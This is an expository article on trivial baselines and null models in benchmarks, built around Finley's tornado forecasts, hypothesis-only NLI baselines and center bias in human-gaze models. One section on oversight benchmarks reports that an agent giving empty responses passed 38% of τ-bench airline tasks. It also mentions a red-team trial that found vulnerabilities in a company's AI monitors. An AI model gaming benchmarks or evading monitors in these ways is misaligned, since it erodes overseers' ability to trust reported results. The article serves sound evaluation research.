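# Trivial Baselines and Null Models in Interpretability and Oversight Benchmarks

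## Why a score needs a baseline

A benchmark is a set of test items with known correct answers and a rule for scoring a system's responses. Artificial intelligence researchers use benchmarks to compare many kinds of systems, including interpretability methods, which aim to show how a neural network arrives at its outputs, and monitors, which check the work of AI systems and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. A benchmark score means little without a comparison. A score of 90% is good if guessing earns 10%, but poor if giving the same answer to every item earns 95%. Trivial baselines and null models provide this comparison. They are predictors that lack the ability being tested, so their scores show how many points a system can earn without it.

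Meteorologists met the problem in the nineteenth century, in a case small enough to work through by hand.

### Finley's tornadoes

From March to May 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Each forecast stated whether conditions in a district favored tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results that Finley published that July:

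| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%, counting 28 correct forecasts of a tornado and 2,680 of no tornado. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. The constant forecast loses Finley's 28 correct tornado forecasts but avoids his 72 false alarms, a net gain of 44.

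Finley did know something about tornadoes. Someone who placed 100 tornado warnings at random among the same 2,803 occasions could expect about 1.8 hits. Finley had 28, a little over 15 times as many, as Ebert and Milne (2022) point out in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. The constant forecast of "no tornado" never warns of one. Accuracy does not reveal either fact because it gives a correct "no tornado" the same credit as a correctly forecast tornado, and 98% of the occasions had no tornado.

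### Lift and skill

The constant forecast gets its points from the *prior*, meaning whatever one can predict about the correct answers before looking at the individual item. Here the prior is that tornadoes are rare. In another benchmark, it may be that the correct answer tends to come last or to be the longest. A *trivial baseline* is a rule that uses the prior and ignores the content of the items. The answers that a benchmark counts as correct are its *gold labels*, though they can be wrong. Finley's came from some 800 reporting stations, which he thought too few to cover the districts, so a few of the "no tornado" entries may be tornadoes that nobody reported.

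A *null model* is a predictor that someone builds on purpose to lack the ability under test while keeping everything else that could earn points. For Finley the constant forecast will do. Two numbers then compare a method with its null:

- *lift* = the method's accuracy − the accuracy of the best matching null model
- *skill score* = lift ÷ (1 − the null model's accuracy)

A skill score divides the lift over the null by the room left above the null, so 0 equals the null, 1 is perfect, and a negative value means that the null did better. The constant forecast made only 51 errors, which left little room for improvement. Finley's lift over it is −44/2,803, or −0.016, which looks negligible, but his skill score is −44/51, or −0.86.

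A skill score depends on the null model, so readers can't interpret it without knowing which baseline scores zero. A random forecaster who issued as many tornado warnings as Finley did would be right about 94.7% of the time, and against that null Finley's skill score is 0.36. In November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which Finley raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gives 0.52. All three scores are correct, but the −0.86 compares Finley's accuracy with that of a constant forecast, while the other two measure whether his warnings were related to tornadoes.

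*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents label items within fixed budgets, applies the same arithmetic to AI systems. It sets zero at the score of uninformative answers, such as an empty string or a confidence of 0.5, and one at the score of the gold labels graded against themselves.

### The test that needed only half the question

The closest precedent in language AI comes from natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Given a premise about two dogs running through a field, "there are animals outdoors" is an entailment and a sentence about pets on a couch is a contradiction. Because the label describes a relation between the two sentences, a classifier that receives only the hypothesis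 should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

Three 2018 papers, written in parallel, tried this. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used an off-the-shelf text classifier that counts words and word pairs. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) used an even simpler word-counting model. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network and ran it on ten datasets, the largest of which were SNLI and MultiNLI.

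| Dataset | Source | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| SNLI | Tsuchiya | 34.3% | 63.3% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | Gururangan and colleagues | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | Gururangan and colleagues | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| SPR | Poliak and colleagues | 65.4% | 86.6% |
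| SICK | Tsuchiya | 56.7% | 56.7% |

A network that was given only one of the two sentences in each example did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR, a dataset about the properties of participants in an event, it also beat the best published system, which used both sentences and scored 80.6%.

The leak in SNLI and MultiNLI came from the way people wrote the sentences. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, received a premise and had to quickly invent one hypothesis for each label, so they fell into habits. For a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For an entailment, they replaced a specific noun with a general word ("animal", "outdoors"), and for a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer, so length helped predict the label. SICK, which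 used hand-written rules to derive its sentences, shows no such leak, and Tsuchiya suspects that this difference is the cause. It can't be the full explanation, because SPR also came from templates and leaks badly.

A *shortcut* is a regularity that yields correct answers without the ability under test. A dataset can contain a shortcut that full systems don't use, so two of the papers checked whether they do. Tsuchiya replaced every word of every premise with a blank symbol, and a network trained on both sentences still got 54.1% of the SNLI test items right. Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into items that their one-sentence classifier got right and items that it got wrong. The best of three strong systems scored 93.4% on the first group, 72.7% on the second, and 86.5% overall. Its skill score is 0.79 if zero is set at the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and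 0.59 if zero is set at the accuracy of the one-sentence classifier. The system could do some inference, but less than its overall accuracy suggested.

The one-sentence classifier is a null model in the full sense because it keeps the vocabulary, sentence lengths and training data, and lacks only the ability to compare two sentences. A *simple competitor* is a simple method that does use the content under test, such as counting the words that premise and hypothesis share. A system that loses to a simple competitor may still have the ability in question, but it has not justified the extra resources it uses. Losing to a null model is worse because the score then gives no evidence of the ability.

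The problem persists eight years later, and language models have made it easier to produce. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports an experiment in which three language models wrote hypotheses under the instructions once given to the SNLI crowd workers. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86–96% accuracy on the models' text, against 72% on the human-written originals. GPT-4's hypotheses contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Multiple-choice tests can also be partly solved without the questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained on the answer options alone scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge where chance is 10%. The same model scored 23% when it was prompted with the options but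 not trained on them, so a weak baseline can make a flawed benchmark look sound.

On some datasets, models do no better than chance when given only part of the input. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, models that received only the hypothesis scored 21–29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. A high score on partial input is not always a sign of cheating. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models that infer the missing question from the options and then answer it, which takes some ability. We can fairly conclude from a high score only that the benchmark does not require the whole question.

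### What is at stake in interpretability and oversight

An interpretability benchmark measures whether a method correctly explains how a model works. That requires independent knowledge of the model's workings, which is scarce, so designers often create it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists three examples. InterpBench plants known algorithms in small networks and checks whether a method can recover them. RAVEL tests whether a method can separate the different attributes that a model stores about a thing. MIB tests whether a method can find the parts of a network that carry out a controlled task such as arithmetic. Beyond this, the field has no agreed standard. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), different families of methods optimize for different quantities, which makes their reported improvements hard to compare.

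In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) name three practical uses for interpretability methods: repairing a known fault at its source, detecting faulty reasoning behind an answer that looks fine, and predicting failures before they happen. They add that the methods can do this only if their claims can be refuted. A benchmark should be able to refute those claims, but it can't if a rule that ignores the model would also pass. An engineer who trusts a score from such a benchmark may repair a component that had nothing to do with the fault, or clear a model whose reasoning nobody has examined.

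An oversight benchmark measures whether a monitor catches what it should. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) distinguish two jobs in monitoring AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools: deciding whether a run failed and identifying the step where it went wrong. Both jobs have strong priors, since failed runs tend to be longer and always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the paper's data.

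Oversight benchmarks often produce tables much like Finley's, because failures are usually rare. *AutoRAS* (2026), a paper on designing systems of AI agents, tests four language models as monitors on 100 runs that human annotators had labelled for nine types of failure. The monitors agreed with 94.9% to 96.6% of the 900 yes-or-no labels. How good that is depends on how many of the labels are "yes". If, for example, 50 were, a monitor that always answered "no" would score 94.4% without catching any failures.

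An agent can also score on a benchmark without doing any work. In τ-bench's airline test, an agent handles customer requests, some of which the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for those requests is to change nothing, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

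The stakes are rising for monitors because AI companies now rely on them to supervise agents that work inside the company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that outside evaluators examine whether these monitors reliably flag harmful behavior. They base this partly on a March 2026 trial in which one staff member of the evaluation organization METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several unknown vulnerabilities. A company that assumes a monitor with 95% accuracy catches 95% of harmful behavior could give its agents more freedom than the monitor's performance justifies.

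### Two words with two meanings

"Baseline" has a second sense in interpretability. Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input, and some of them measure from a reference input called a baseline, often an all-black image. Integrated Gradients, the best-known example, moves in small steps from the baseline to the real image and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) uses the word in this sense. It criticizes interpretation methods for leaving the reference point unstated, which is a separate issue from whether anyone compared the methods with a null model.

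"Saliency map" is the more confusing term, because both of its meanings refer to a photograph overlaid with bright patches. In eye-tracking research, the patches show where a gaze model predicts people will look. In interpretability, they form an explanation heatmap, which marks the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision. Researchers can test a gaze model directly against recorded eye movements, but they have no comparable record of what mattered to a classifier, so designers of heatmap benchmarks have often used the object's location instead. A blob in the middle of the picture is a trivial baseline for both kinds of map, because people tend to look there and photographers tend to place objects there.

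## How the center of the image outscored models of human gaze

People see fine detail only with a small area at the center of the retina, so they examine a picture through a series of short pauses, called fixations, with quick jumps, called saccades, in between. An eye tracker films the eye and records where the fixations land. A gaze model assigns a value to every point in the picture, and a good model gives high values to the places where people fixate and low values to the rest.

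Psychologists have used such tests to judge the saliency theory of attention, the idea that things attract the eye when they differ from their surroundings, as a red line does among green ones. The Itti and Koch model of 1998, on which most early gaze models were based, implements this theory by measuring local contrast in color, brightness and orientation and adding the results into a map. When these maps matched human fixations on photographs, many researchers took the match as evidence for the theory.

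The most common score is AUC, the area under the curve. To compute it, a researcher takes, say, the highest-valued 10% of the map, counts the share of fixations that fall inside it, and repeats this at every other cutoff. The result equals the chance that the map gives a random fixated point a higher value than a random point elsewhere. Random guessing scores 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on why a point has a high value, so if fixations gather in the middle of most pictures, a map that always gives the middle high values will score well.

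### Why gaze gathers at the center

People tend to look near the center of an image, a tendency researchers call *center bias*. In 2007 the psychologist Benjamin Tatler showed that this happens largely regardless of what a scene shows or what viewers have to do. *Deriving an appropriate baseline for describing fixation behaviour* (Clarke and Tatler, 2014) later examined ten datasets in which people had viewed scenes freely, searched them, memorized them or named the objects in them, and found that the average fixation lay at the center of the image.

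The experimental setup might explain why people look at the center. Most trials begin with a cross in the middle of the screen, so people are already looking there when the picture appears, and because most eye movements are short, their gaze might stay nearby. Tatler tested this by moving the cross away from the middle. The first saccades still went to the center of the picture, which rules out the cross as the main cause. The cross does affect the data, though, since Rothkegel found in a doctoral thesis that the starting position influences where people look for up to five seconds.

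Tatler suggested instead that the center might be a good place to start exploring, or that looking there might help people take in the gist of a scene quickly. Later experiments make a deliberate strategy less likely. *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016) reports four experiments in which observers had to wait before making their first saccade, and the wait weakened the center bias. People have more control over slow eye movements than over fast ones, so a strategy should have survived the delay. Wolf and Lappe (2021), in *Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images*, looked directly for an involuntary response. They showed 18 people photographs with one conspicuous object above or below the middle and, in one condition, told them to look at the object. Early saccades still veered toward the image center. The objects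 also attracted saccades, and their effect was stronger than the center's when the two competed.

The screen may contribute too, because experimenters usually show pictures in the middle of it. *Scene and screen center bias early eye movements in scene viewing* (Bindemann, 2010) separated the two centers by shifting scenes sideways while observers searched them for people. Early gaze leaned toward the centers of both the scene and the screen. Bindemann warned that the bias toward the screen's center could be an artifact in other experiments. The size of the screen's effect remains uncertain. A similar test with videos, described below, found little effect. A 2026 conference poster, *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of its Position on the Display*, reports that early fixations lean toward the middle of the picture wherever it appears, although the distance from the starting marker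 matters.

The last possible explanation for the center bias is that photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and the evidence for it conflicts. Tatler compared pictures whose conspicuous features lay near the center with pictures whose features lay near the edges, and found a center bias of about the same strength in both. By contrast, *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes* (Tseng, Carmi and colleagues, 2009) found that the bias correlated strongly with how centrally filmmakers had placed the interesting things, as rated by five people. The study recorded 17 other people watching 40 MTV-style video clips, with an abrupt change of scene every two to four seconds. Viewing strategy mattered just after each cut. In an extra experiment with five participants, Tseng and colleagues moved the videos around a large screen and found that the screen's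 center contributed very little to the bias.

Wolf and Lappe suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Tatler used still pictures, while Tseng and colleagues used videos. Tatler also measured low-level features such as contrast, while Tseng and colleagues relied on people's judgments of what was interesting, which probably depend on objects. Both results could therefore be right if gaze follows objects to the edge of a picture but doesn't follow contrast there. The videos may also exaggerate the bias, because viewers look afresh after every cut, and their first looks are the most strongly biased toward the center.

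The bias also changes over time. In *Task-dependence in scene perception*, the same people did four tasks on the same pictures. Center bias was equally strong in every task for the earliest fixations, then declined over the next one to two seconds. From about 400 milliseconds onward, its strength depended on the task. *Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* describes center bias as probably a mixture of many weak biases, which fits this evidence better than any single cause. Experimenters can move the starting cross or the picture, but removing the effect of the photographer's habits requires different photographs.

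### The 2012 MIT benchmark

Researchers used to test each new gaze model on new pictures, which made models hard to compare. Judd, Durand and Torralba (2012), in *A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations*, tested ten models on the same 300 photographs. They recorded the eye movements of 39 observers, who together made between 176 and 456 fixations on each photograph. They kept the recordings private so that nobody could tune a model to them.

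They also scored three reference predictors. One picked pixels at random. One was a smooth blob, brightest in the middle and stretched to the shape of the photograph. The last used some observers' fixations to predict those of others, as an estimate of the best score a model could hope for. The supplement to the benchmark gives these AUC scores, along with those of three typical models before and after the researchers mixed the blob into their maps:

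| Predictor | AUC alone | AUC with the blob mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Other observers | 0.907 | |
| Center blob | 0.783 | |
| AIM | 0.751 | 0.820 |
| Torralba | 0.684 | 0.806 |
| SUN | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Random pixels | 0.503 | |

The blob scores about 70% of the way from random guessing to human performance without using the content of the photographs. Only two of the ten models beat it, and both already gave more weight to the center of the image. They were GBVS, a variant of the Itti and Koch model that compares regions across the whole image, and a model that Judd and colleagues had earlier trained on eye-tracking data.

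The right-hand column explains much of the ranking. Judd and colleagues used 100 photographs from an earlier dataset to choose the best weight for the blob, then applied that weight to the benchmark. AIM, which looks for statistically surprising regions, had scored below the blob. With the blob mixed in, it scored 0.820 and passed both earlier winners, which reached 0.813 with the same change. The original ranking therefore partly reflected which designers had built in a preference for the center.

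In this experiment, AIM alone predicted human gaze worse than the null model, a central blob. But AIM and the blob together scored 0.037 higher than the blob alone, so AIM's maps contained some information about gaze that the blob lacked. When a model loses to a null model, we can't tell from that single score whether it has no useful information or has some but leaves out the center prior.

The blob may also have been too weak a baseline. Its shape followed the proportions of the photograph, and Clarke and Tatler point out that this choice had no empirical basis. A blob that better fitted the actual spread of fixations could have scored higher, which would have made the two winning models look less impressive. Clarke and Tatler propose an oval with a fixed width and height, taken from the average of their ten datasets, so researchers don't have to refit it for each experiment.

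*Quantitative Analysis of Human-Model Agreement in Visual Saliency Modeling* (Borji, Sihite and Itti, 2012) compared 35 models and found that the existing datasets were highly center-biased, which affected some of the scores. The MIT photographs have nevertheless remained the standard test, and according to *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), scores on them have begun to level off. The best gaze models have long scored higher than the blob. DeepGaze II, a neural network trained on human fixations, has an AUC of 0.876 on the 300 photographs.

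A center-only baseline still scores well on CAT2000, a second set of pictures on the MIT/Tuebingen Saliency Benchmark, which continues the 2012 project. Its AUC there is 0.8445, higher than those of two deep neural networks, SALICON (0.8406) and EML-NET (0.8310). Researchers have since adopted metrics that correct for center bias, including shuffled AUC and information gain, but a reader who looks only at the plain AUC column could still mistake a score below the baseline for a good result.

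### Models that lost to their own center bias

In 2020 the psychologists Taylor Hayes and John Henderson built a more exact null model. A generic blob may have a different shape from the center bias of the model under test, so they made a separate null for each gaze model by averaging its maps for 459 photographs. Averaging removes what is specific to each scene and leaves the model's general preference for certain parts of the picture. The average map is the same for every scene, whatever the scene shows.

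Among GBVS, AIM and a blurred version of the Itti and Koch model, GBVS had the strongest center bias. The bias was 17% weaker in the blurred Itti and Koch model and 47% weaker in AIM.

Hayes and Henderson then compared the models with people's eye movements in three tasks. In one, 65 people memorized 40 scenes. In another, 50 people rated how much they liked 50 scenes. In the third, 38 people searched scenes for small letter Ls, placed at random in half of the scenes. The analysis used only the 40 scenes without letters, so no target could attract the eye. Everyone looked at each scene for 12 seconds. Because the letters could be anywhere, searchers had a reason to look away from the center, and their center bias was 18% weaker than the memorizers'.

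The score was the squared correlation between a map and the density of fixations, which is the share of the variation in fixation density that the map explains. The table shows how much more or less each full model explained than its own center bias did, in percentage points:

| Task | GBVS | Itti and Koch | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing scenes | −8.1 | −25.5 | −33.2 |
| Rating scenes | −13.3 | −25.8 | −32.5 |
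| Searching for letters | +4.8 | +6.8 | +5.3 |

In the two tasks with a strong center bias, the models explained on average 23 percentage points less than their center biases alone, so using the image content made their predictions worse. AIM lost the most because it relies least on the center, and scene content makes up a larger part of its maps. In the search task, all three models slightly outperformed their nulls, largely because the nulls were weaker. The center predicts gaze less well when people have a reason to look elsewhere.

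The center biases outscored the saliency models from the first recorded fixation. Hayes and Henderson checked this by repeating the analysis with that fixation alone, then with the first two, and so on. The check matters because a defender of saliency theory might argue that contrast guides only the first few fixations, before people have understood the scene.

Hayes and Henderson concluded that saliency theory does not offer a compelling account of where people look in real scenes. Their experiment shows that these three models, as built, owed their success to center bias. It is weaker evidence that contrast doesn't help predict gaze, because the full models mixed contrast and center bias in fixed proportions, and a bad mixture can predict worse than one good component alone. In the MIT benchmark, changing the mixture raised AIM's score from 0.751 to 0.820. *The impact of visual features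 on fixations while viewing natural scenes* (Pham, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which brightness, contrast and edge density strongly predicted fixations after the analysis accounted for center bias.

The same experiment compared the gaze models with "meaning maps." Henderson and Hayes had proposed that meaning guides the eye, and they had devised the maps to measure it. They cut each scene into overlapping circular patches, 300 small and 108 large, and showed raters one patch at a time, without the rest of the scene. In all, 369 people used a six-point scale to rate how informative or recognizable the patches were, with three people rating each patch. The smoothed average of the ratings became the map. To make the comparison fair, the researchers multiplied each meaning map by the center bias of the gaze model it was compared with.

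Meaning maps beat the center biases in every task, by an average of 9.7 points for memorizing, 10.3 for rating and 10.0 for searching. The gaze models failed to beat the center biases in two of the three tasks. However, the comparison between meaning maps and gaze models was not quite equal, because multiplication applies the center bias to the entire meaning map, whereas each gaze model used whatever mixture of content and center bias its own program produced. Some of the gap in their scores may come from this difference.

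In 2021 Marek Pedziwiatr and colleagues raised two other objections. DeepGaze II predicted fixations better than meaning maps did, so the maps' success against three older models did not show that meaning predicts gaze better than image features in general. The critics also altered scenes so that an object no longer belonged where it was. Human gaze shifted with the change in meaning, but the meaning maps and DeepGaze II's predictions did not. Henderson and colleagues answered that meaning maps measure how much recognizable content each part of a scene holds, and were never meant to capture whether an object fits its surroundings. Under that defense the maps are still useful for predicting gaze, but "meaning" in the original claim has to be read more narrowly.

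### Whether objects or contrast guide the eye

A separate dispute shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of comparison model, even when every model uses the image's content. In *Objects predict fixations better than early saliency* (2008), Einhäuser, Spain and Perona proposed that people look at interesting objects, and that contrast matters only because objects tend to have it. They recorded people's eye movements on photographs of everyday scenes while they judged the picture as art, analyzed its content or searched it. After each photograph, the observers named the objects they had seen. The researchers outlined these objects by hand and weighted each one by how often people had named it. The resulting object maps predicted fixations better than an early saliency model did in all three tasks.

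Object maps are a competitor to the saliency model rather than a null model, because they contain a lot of information about the picture, all of it supplied by people. If the saliency model lost to them, that would suggest that contrast is the wrong image content to use for predicting gaze. The 2008 comparison was also vulnerable to center bias because, as Clarke and Tatler note, it drew its comparison points evenly from the whole image. That method gives a map credit for any tendency to have higher values in the middle, whether it comes from objects, contrast or a blob.

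*Objects do not predict fixations better than early saliency* (Borji, Sihite and Itti, 2013) reanalyzed the data from the original 93 photographs and reached the opposite result. Its main criticism was that the 2008 study had tested the contrast theory with an inadequate saliency model. Newer saliency models outperformed the original object maps, which treated every point inside an object as equally likely to attract a fixation.

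The 2015 reply, *Overt attention in natural scenes*, added a center bias to the object model, applied to each object instead of the whole image. People tend to look near the middle of an object, so the new model gave higher values to each object's center and lower values to its edges. With this change, the object model again did as well as the best saliency models. The 2013 result had therefore depended on an assumption about where within an object people look, which has little to do with whether objects attract the eye.

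A tie could not show which model was right, because objects and contrast usually occur in the same places. A saliency model might predict fixations only because it finds objects, and an object model might succeed only because objects have high contrast. The reply reports two further experiments in which the researchers edited photographs to reduce the contrast and other low-level conspicuousness of areas rich in objects. If contrast attracts the eye, people should look at those areas less. The object model predicted fixations on the edited photographs significantly better than early saliency did, both when people named objects and when they viewed the pictures freely.

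These experiments are better evidence than the three rounds of model comparison, because they distinguish between two explanations that make nearly the same predictions on ordinary photographs. They still don't show that objects predict gaze better than every model that works from the pixels. DeepGaze II makes its predictions from the internal features of a network trained to recognize objects, so a win for that model could support either explanation.

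## The metrics eye-tracking research adopted to correct for center bias

A leaderboard can list the blob's AUC beside each model's and leave readers to work out the difference. Gaze researchers went further and adopted *baseline-corrected metrics*, which measure improvement over a stated null model instead of raw accuracy. Shuffled AUC changes which points a map has to tell apart. Information gain compares the probabilities that a model and a null model assign to the places where people looked. These corrections are different enough that a model can score well on one and poorly on the other.

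### Shuffled AUC

AUC pairs a fixated point with another point and measures how often the map gives the fixated point the higher value, counting ties as half. Ordinary AUC draws the other point uniformly from the whole image, so that point usually lies away from the center, while the fixated point is often near it. A map that always gives higher values to more central points will therefore score above 0.5.

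Suppose each picture in a large collection is divided into nine equal cells, three by three, and that across the collection 40% of fixations land in the central cell and 7.5% in each of the others. One picture has a face in a corner cell. On that picture, 40% of fixations land in the center, 30% land on the face, and the other seven cells share the remaining 30% equally. A center-only map ranks the fixated point above the other point in a pair when only the fixated point is central, which has probability 0.4 × 8/9, or 0.36. It ranks the fixated point lower when only the other point is central, which has probability 0.6 × 1/9, or 0.07. The remaining pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is 0.64.

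Shuffled AUC changes only the source of the second point, which now comes from the places where people looked in other pictures. In the example, 40% of these points lie in the central cell. The center-only map wins and loses with equal probability, 0.4 × 0.6, so it scores exactly 0.5. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result on real data. For the 300 MIT photographs, a center prior scores 0.78 on ordinary AUC and 0.51 on shuffled AUC.

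The correction has a cost, which appears when two more maps of the nine cells join the comparison:

| Map | Ordinary AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Center only | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Face only | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Center and face, with the correct probabilities | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The map in the bottom row perfectly describes where people look in this picture, yet its shuffled AUC is lower than that of a map that marks only the face. The correct map ranks the center above the face because more people look at the center. Many of the comparison points in shuffled AUC are also central, and whenever one is compared with a fixation on the face, the correct map ranks the wrong point higher. Shuffled AUC therefore penalizes models that include center bias, as Bylinskii and colleagues point out.

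Shuffled AUC also relies on the other pictures having the same center bias as the one under test. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (Jia and Bruce, 2020) found that spatial biases still affected the metric and proposed a variant called farthest-neighbor AUC. Researchers still use shuffled AUC. For example, *AVAtt* (2026), a dataset of eye movements on paintings, draws its comparison points from fixations on other paintings. It also reports scores for two null models, a smooth central blob and a map of the fixations on all the other paintings.

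### Information gain

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, asked gaze models for probabilities instead of rankings. A model has to spread a total probability of 1 over the picture, and its score depends on how much of it fell where people looked, compared with a baseline that gives every picture the same probabilities:

information gain = (1/N) × Σ [log₂ p_model(xᵢ | imageᵢ) − log₂ p_baseline(xᵢ)]

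Here N is the number of fixations and xᵢ is the location of the i-th one. The unit is bits per fixation. A gain of one bit at a fixation means the model assigned that location twice the baseline's probability, and a loss of one bit means half.

In the nine-cell picture, the baseline gives 0.4 to the center and 0.075 to each other cell. The model gives 0.4 to the center and 0.3 to the face. Suppose that one fixation lands on each:

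| Fixation | Model | Baseline | Gain over the baseline | Gain over a uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Face | 0.3 | 0.075 | 2 bits | 1.43 bits |
| Mean | | | 1 bit | 1.64 bits |

The central fixation adds nothing to the model's score, because the baseline predicted it equally well. The right-hand column compares the model with a weaker baseline, a uniform map that gives 1/9 to every cell. The model scores 1.64 bits against the uniform map, and the center prior alone would score 0.64. The difference, 1.00 bit, is the model's gain over the prior. Because logarithms turn ratios into differences, researchers can always divide a score in bits into the part that comes from the prior and the part that comes from the picture, which they can't do with AUC scores.

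Two well-placed fixations overstate the model's gain. Raising the face's probability to 0.3 lowered the probability of each of the other seven cells from 0.075 to 0.043, so each fixation that lands in one of them subtracts 0.81 bits from the total gain. If people look at the picture exactly as the model predicts, the average gain over many fixations is 0.36 bits.

Information gain does the opposite of shuffled AUC and penalizes a model that leaves out center bias. Suppose a model gives the face a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over the remaining eight cells. It still gains 2 bits for the fixation on the face, but it loses 2.19 bits for the one in the center, where it gave 0.0875 and the baseline gave 0.4. Its mean is −0.10 bits, so it ranks below a baseline that contains no information about where the face is. Information gain fairly measures what a model gets from the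 picture only if the model also has the right center prior, which someone may have to add.

It also punishes overconfidence severely, as some simple predictors from Bylinskii and colleagues show:

| Predictor, 300 MIT photographs | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations of one other observer | 0.80 | 0.64 | −8.49 |
| Center prior | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Fixation map from a different picture | 0.68 | 0.50 | −6.90 |
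| Same value everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.24 |

Another person's fixations on the same photograph carry information about it. Ordinary AUC barely separates them from the center prior, while shuffled AUC shows a clear difference. Their information gain is very low because one person fixates only a few spots, so the resulting map assigns almost no probability to the rest of the picture. When someone else looks there, the logarithm of that near-zero probability is a large negative number. A low information gain can therefore mean that a map has useful content but concentrates its probability far too narrowly.

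DeepGaze I, an early neural network, is a milder case on the CAT2000 pictures of the MIT/Tuebingen Saliency Benchmark. Its AUC is 0.8524, above the center-only baseline's 0.8445, but its information gain is −0.15 bits. It ranks locations slightly better than the baseline does, but its probabilities are worse. Because of such calibration errors, *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026), which predicts sequences of fixations, uses information gain as its main metric and reports AUC only for comparison with older work. It computes one center bias per dataset and uses it for every model tested on that dataset.

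### The floor and the ceiling

Comparing scores in bits with a floor and a ceiling shows how much of human gaze the models explain. The floor is a null model, a map of all the fixations on other pictures, which captures where people tend to look regardless of the content. The ceiling is a model that predicts each person's fixations from those of other people looking at the same picture. Differences between individuals limit its accuracy, as they do for any model without information about who is looking.

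Before 2014, many researchers believed that gaze models had almost reached the ceiling. Kümmerer and colleagues tested this on 463 photographs from MIT1003, a public collection that 15 people had viewed. They used only photographs with the same dimensions, which allowed a better estimate of the floor. Some models had been built for AUC, which depends only on the ranking of locations, so to compare them fairly the researchers fitted a curve that turned each model's values into the best possible probabilities. They also fitted a center bias and an amount of blur for each model, so that none would lose just because its designers had left these out.

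| Predictor | Bits per fixation above a uniform map | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Other observers, same picture (ceiling) | 2.1 | 100% |
| eDN, the best gaze model | 1.29 | 62% |
| Fixations on other pictures (floor) | 0.89 | 42% |

For scale, a predictor that could only identify which quarter of the picture each fixation would land in would score 2 bits. The best model, eDN, reached 62% of the ceiling, but a baseline that ignored the picture reached 42%. eDN therefore captured 34% of the 1.20 bits between that baseline and the ceiling. This is the skill score applied to Finley's tornado forecasts, except that the top of the scale is the agreement between people instead of 1, because gaze can't be predicted perfectly.

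Without the fitted center bias and blur, many of the models scored below the floor. The fitted bias added little to Judd and colleagues' model because it already contained a center bias suited to these photographs. The fitted bias made up only 4% of eDN's score.

Kümmerer and colleagues repeated the analysis on 200 grayscale pictures that other researchers had cropped at random from larger ones, to remove the effect of photographers centering their subjects. The floor's share of the ceiling fell to 34%, and the best model, GBVS, achieved only 22% of the possible gain. The cropping may not be the main reason for the lower score, because the pictures also had no color or people and eDN was not yet available for the test.

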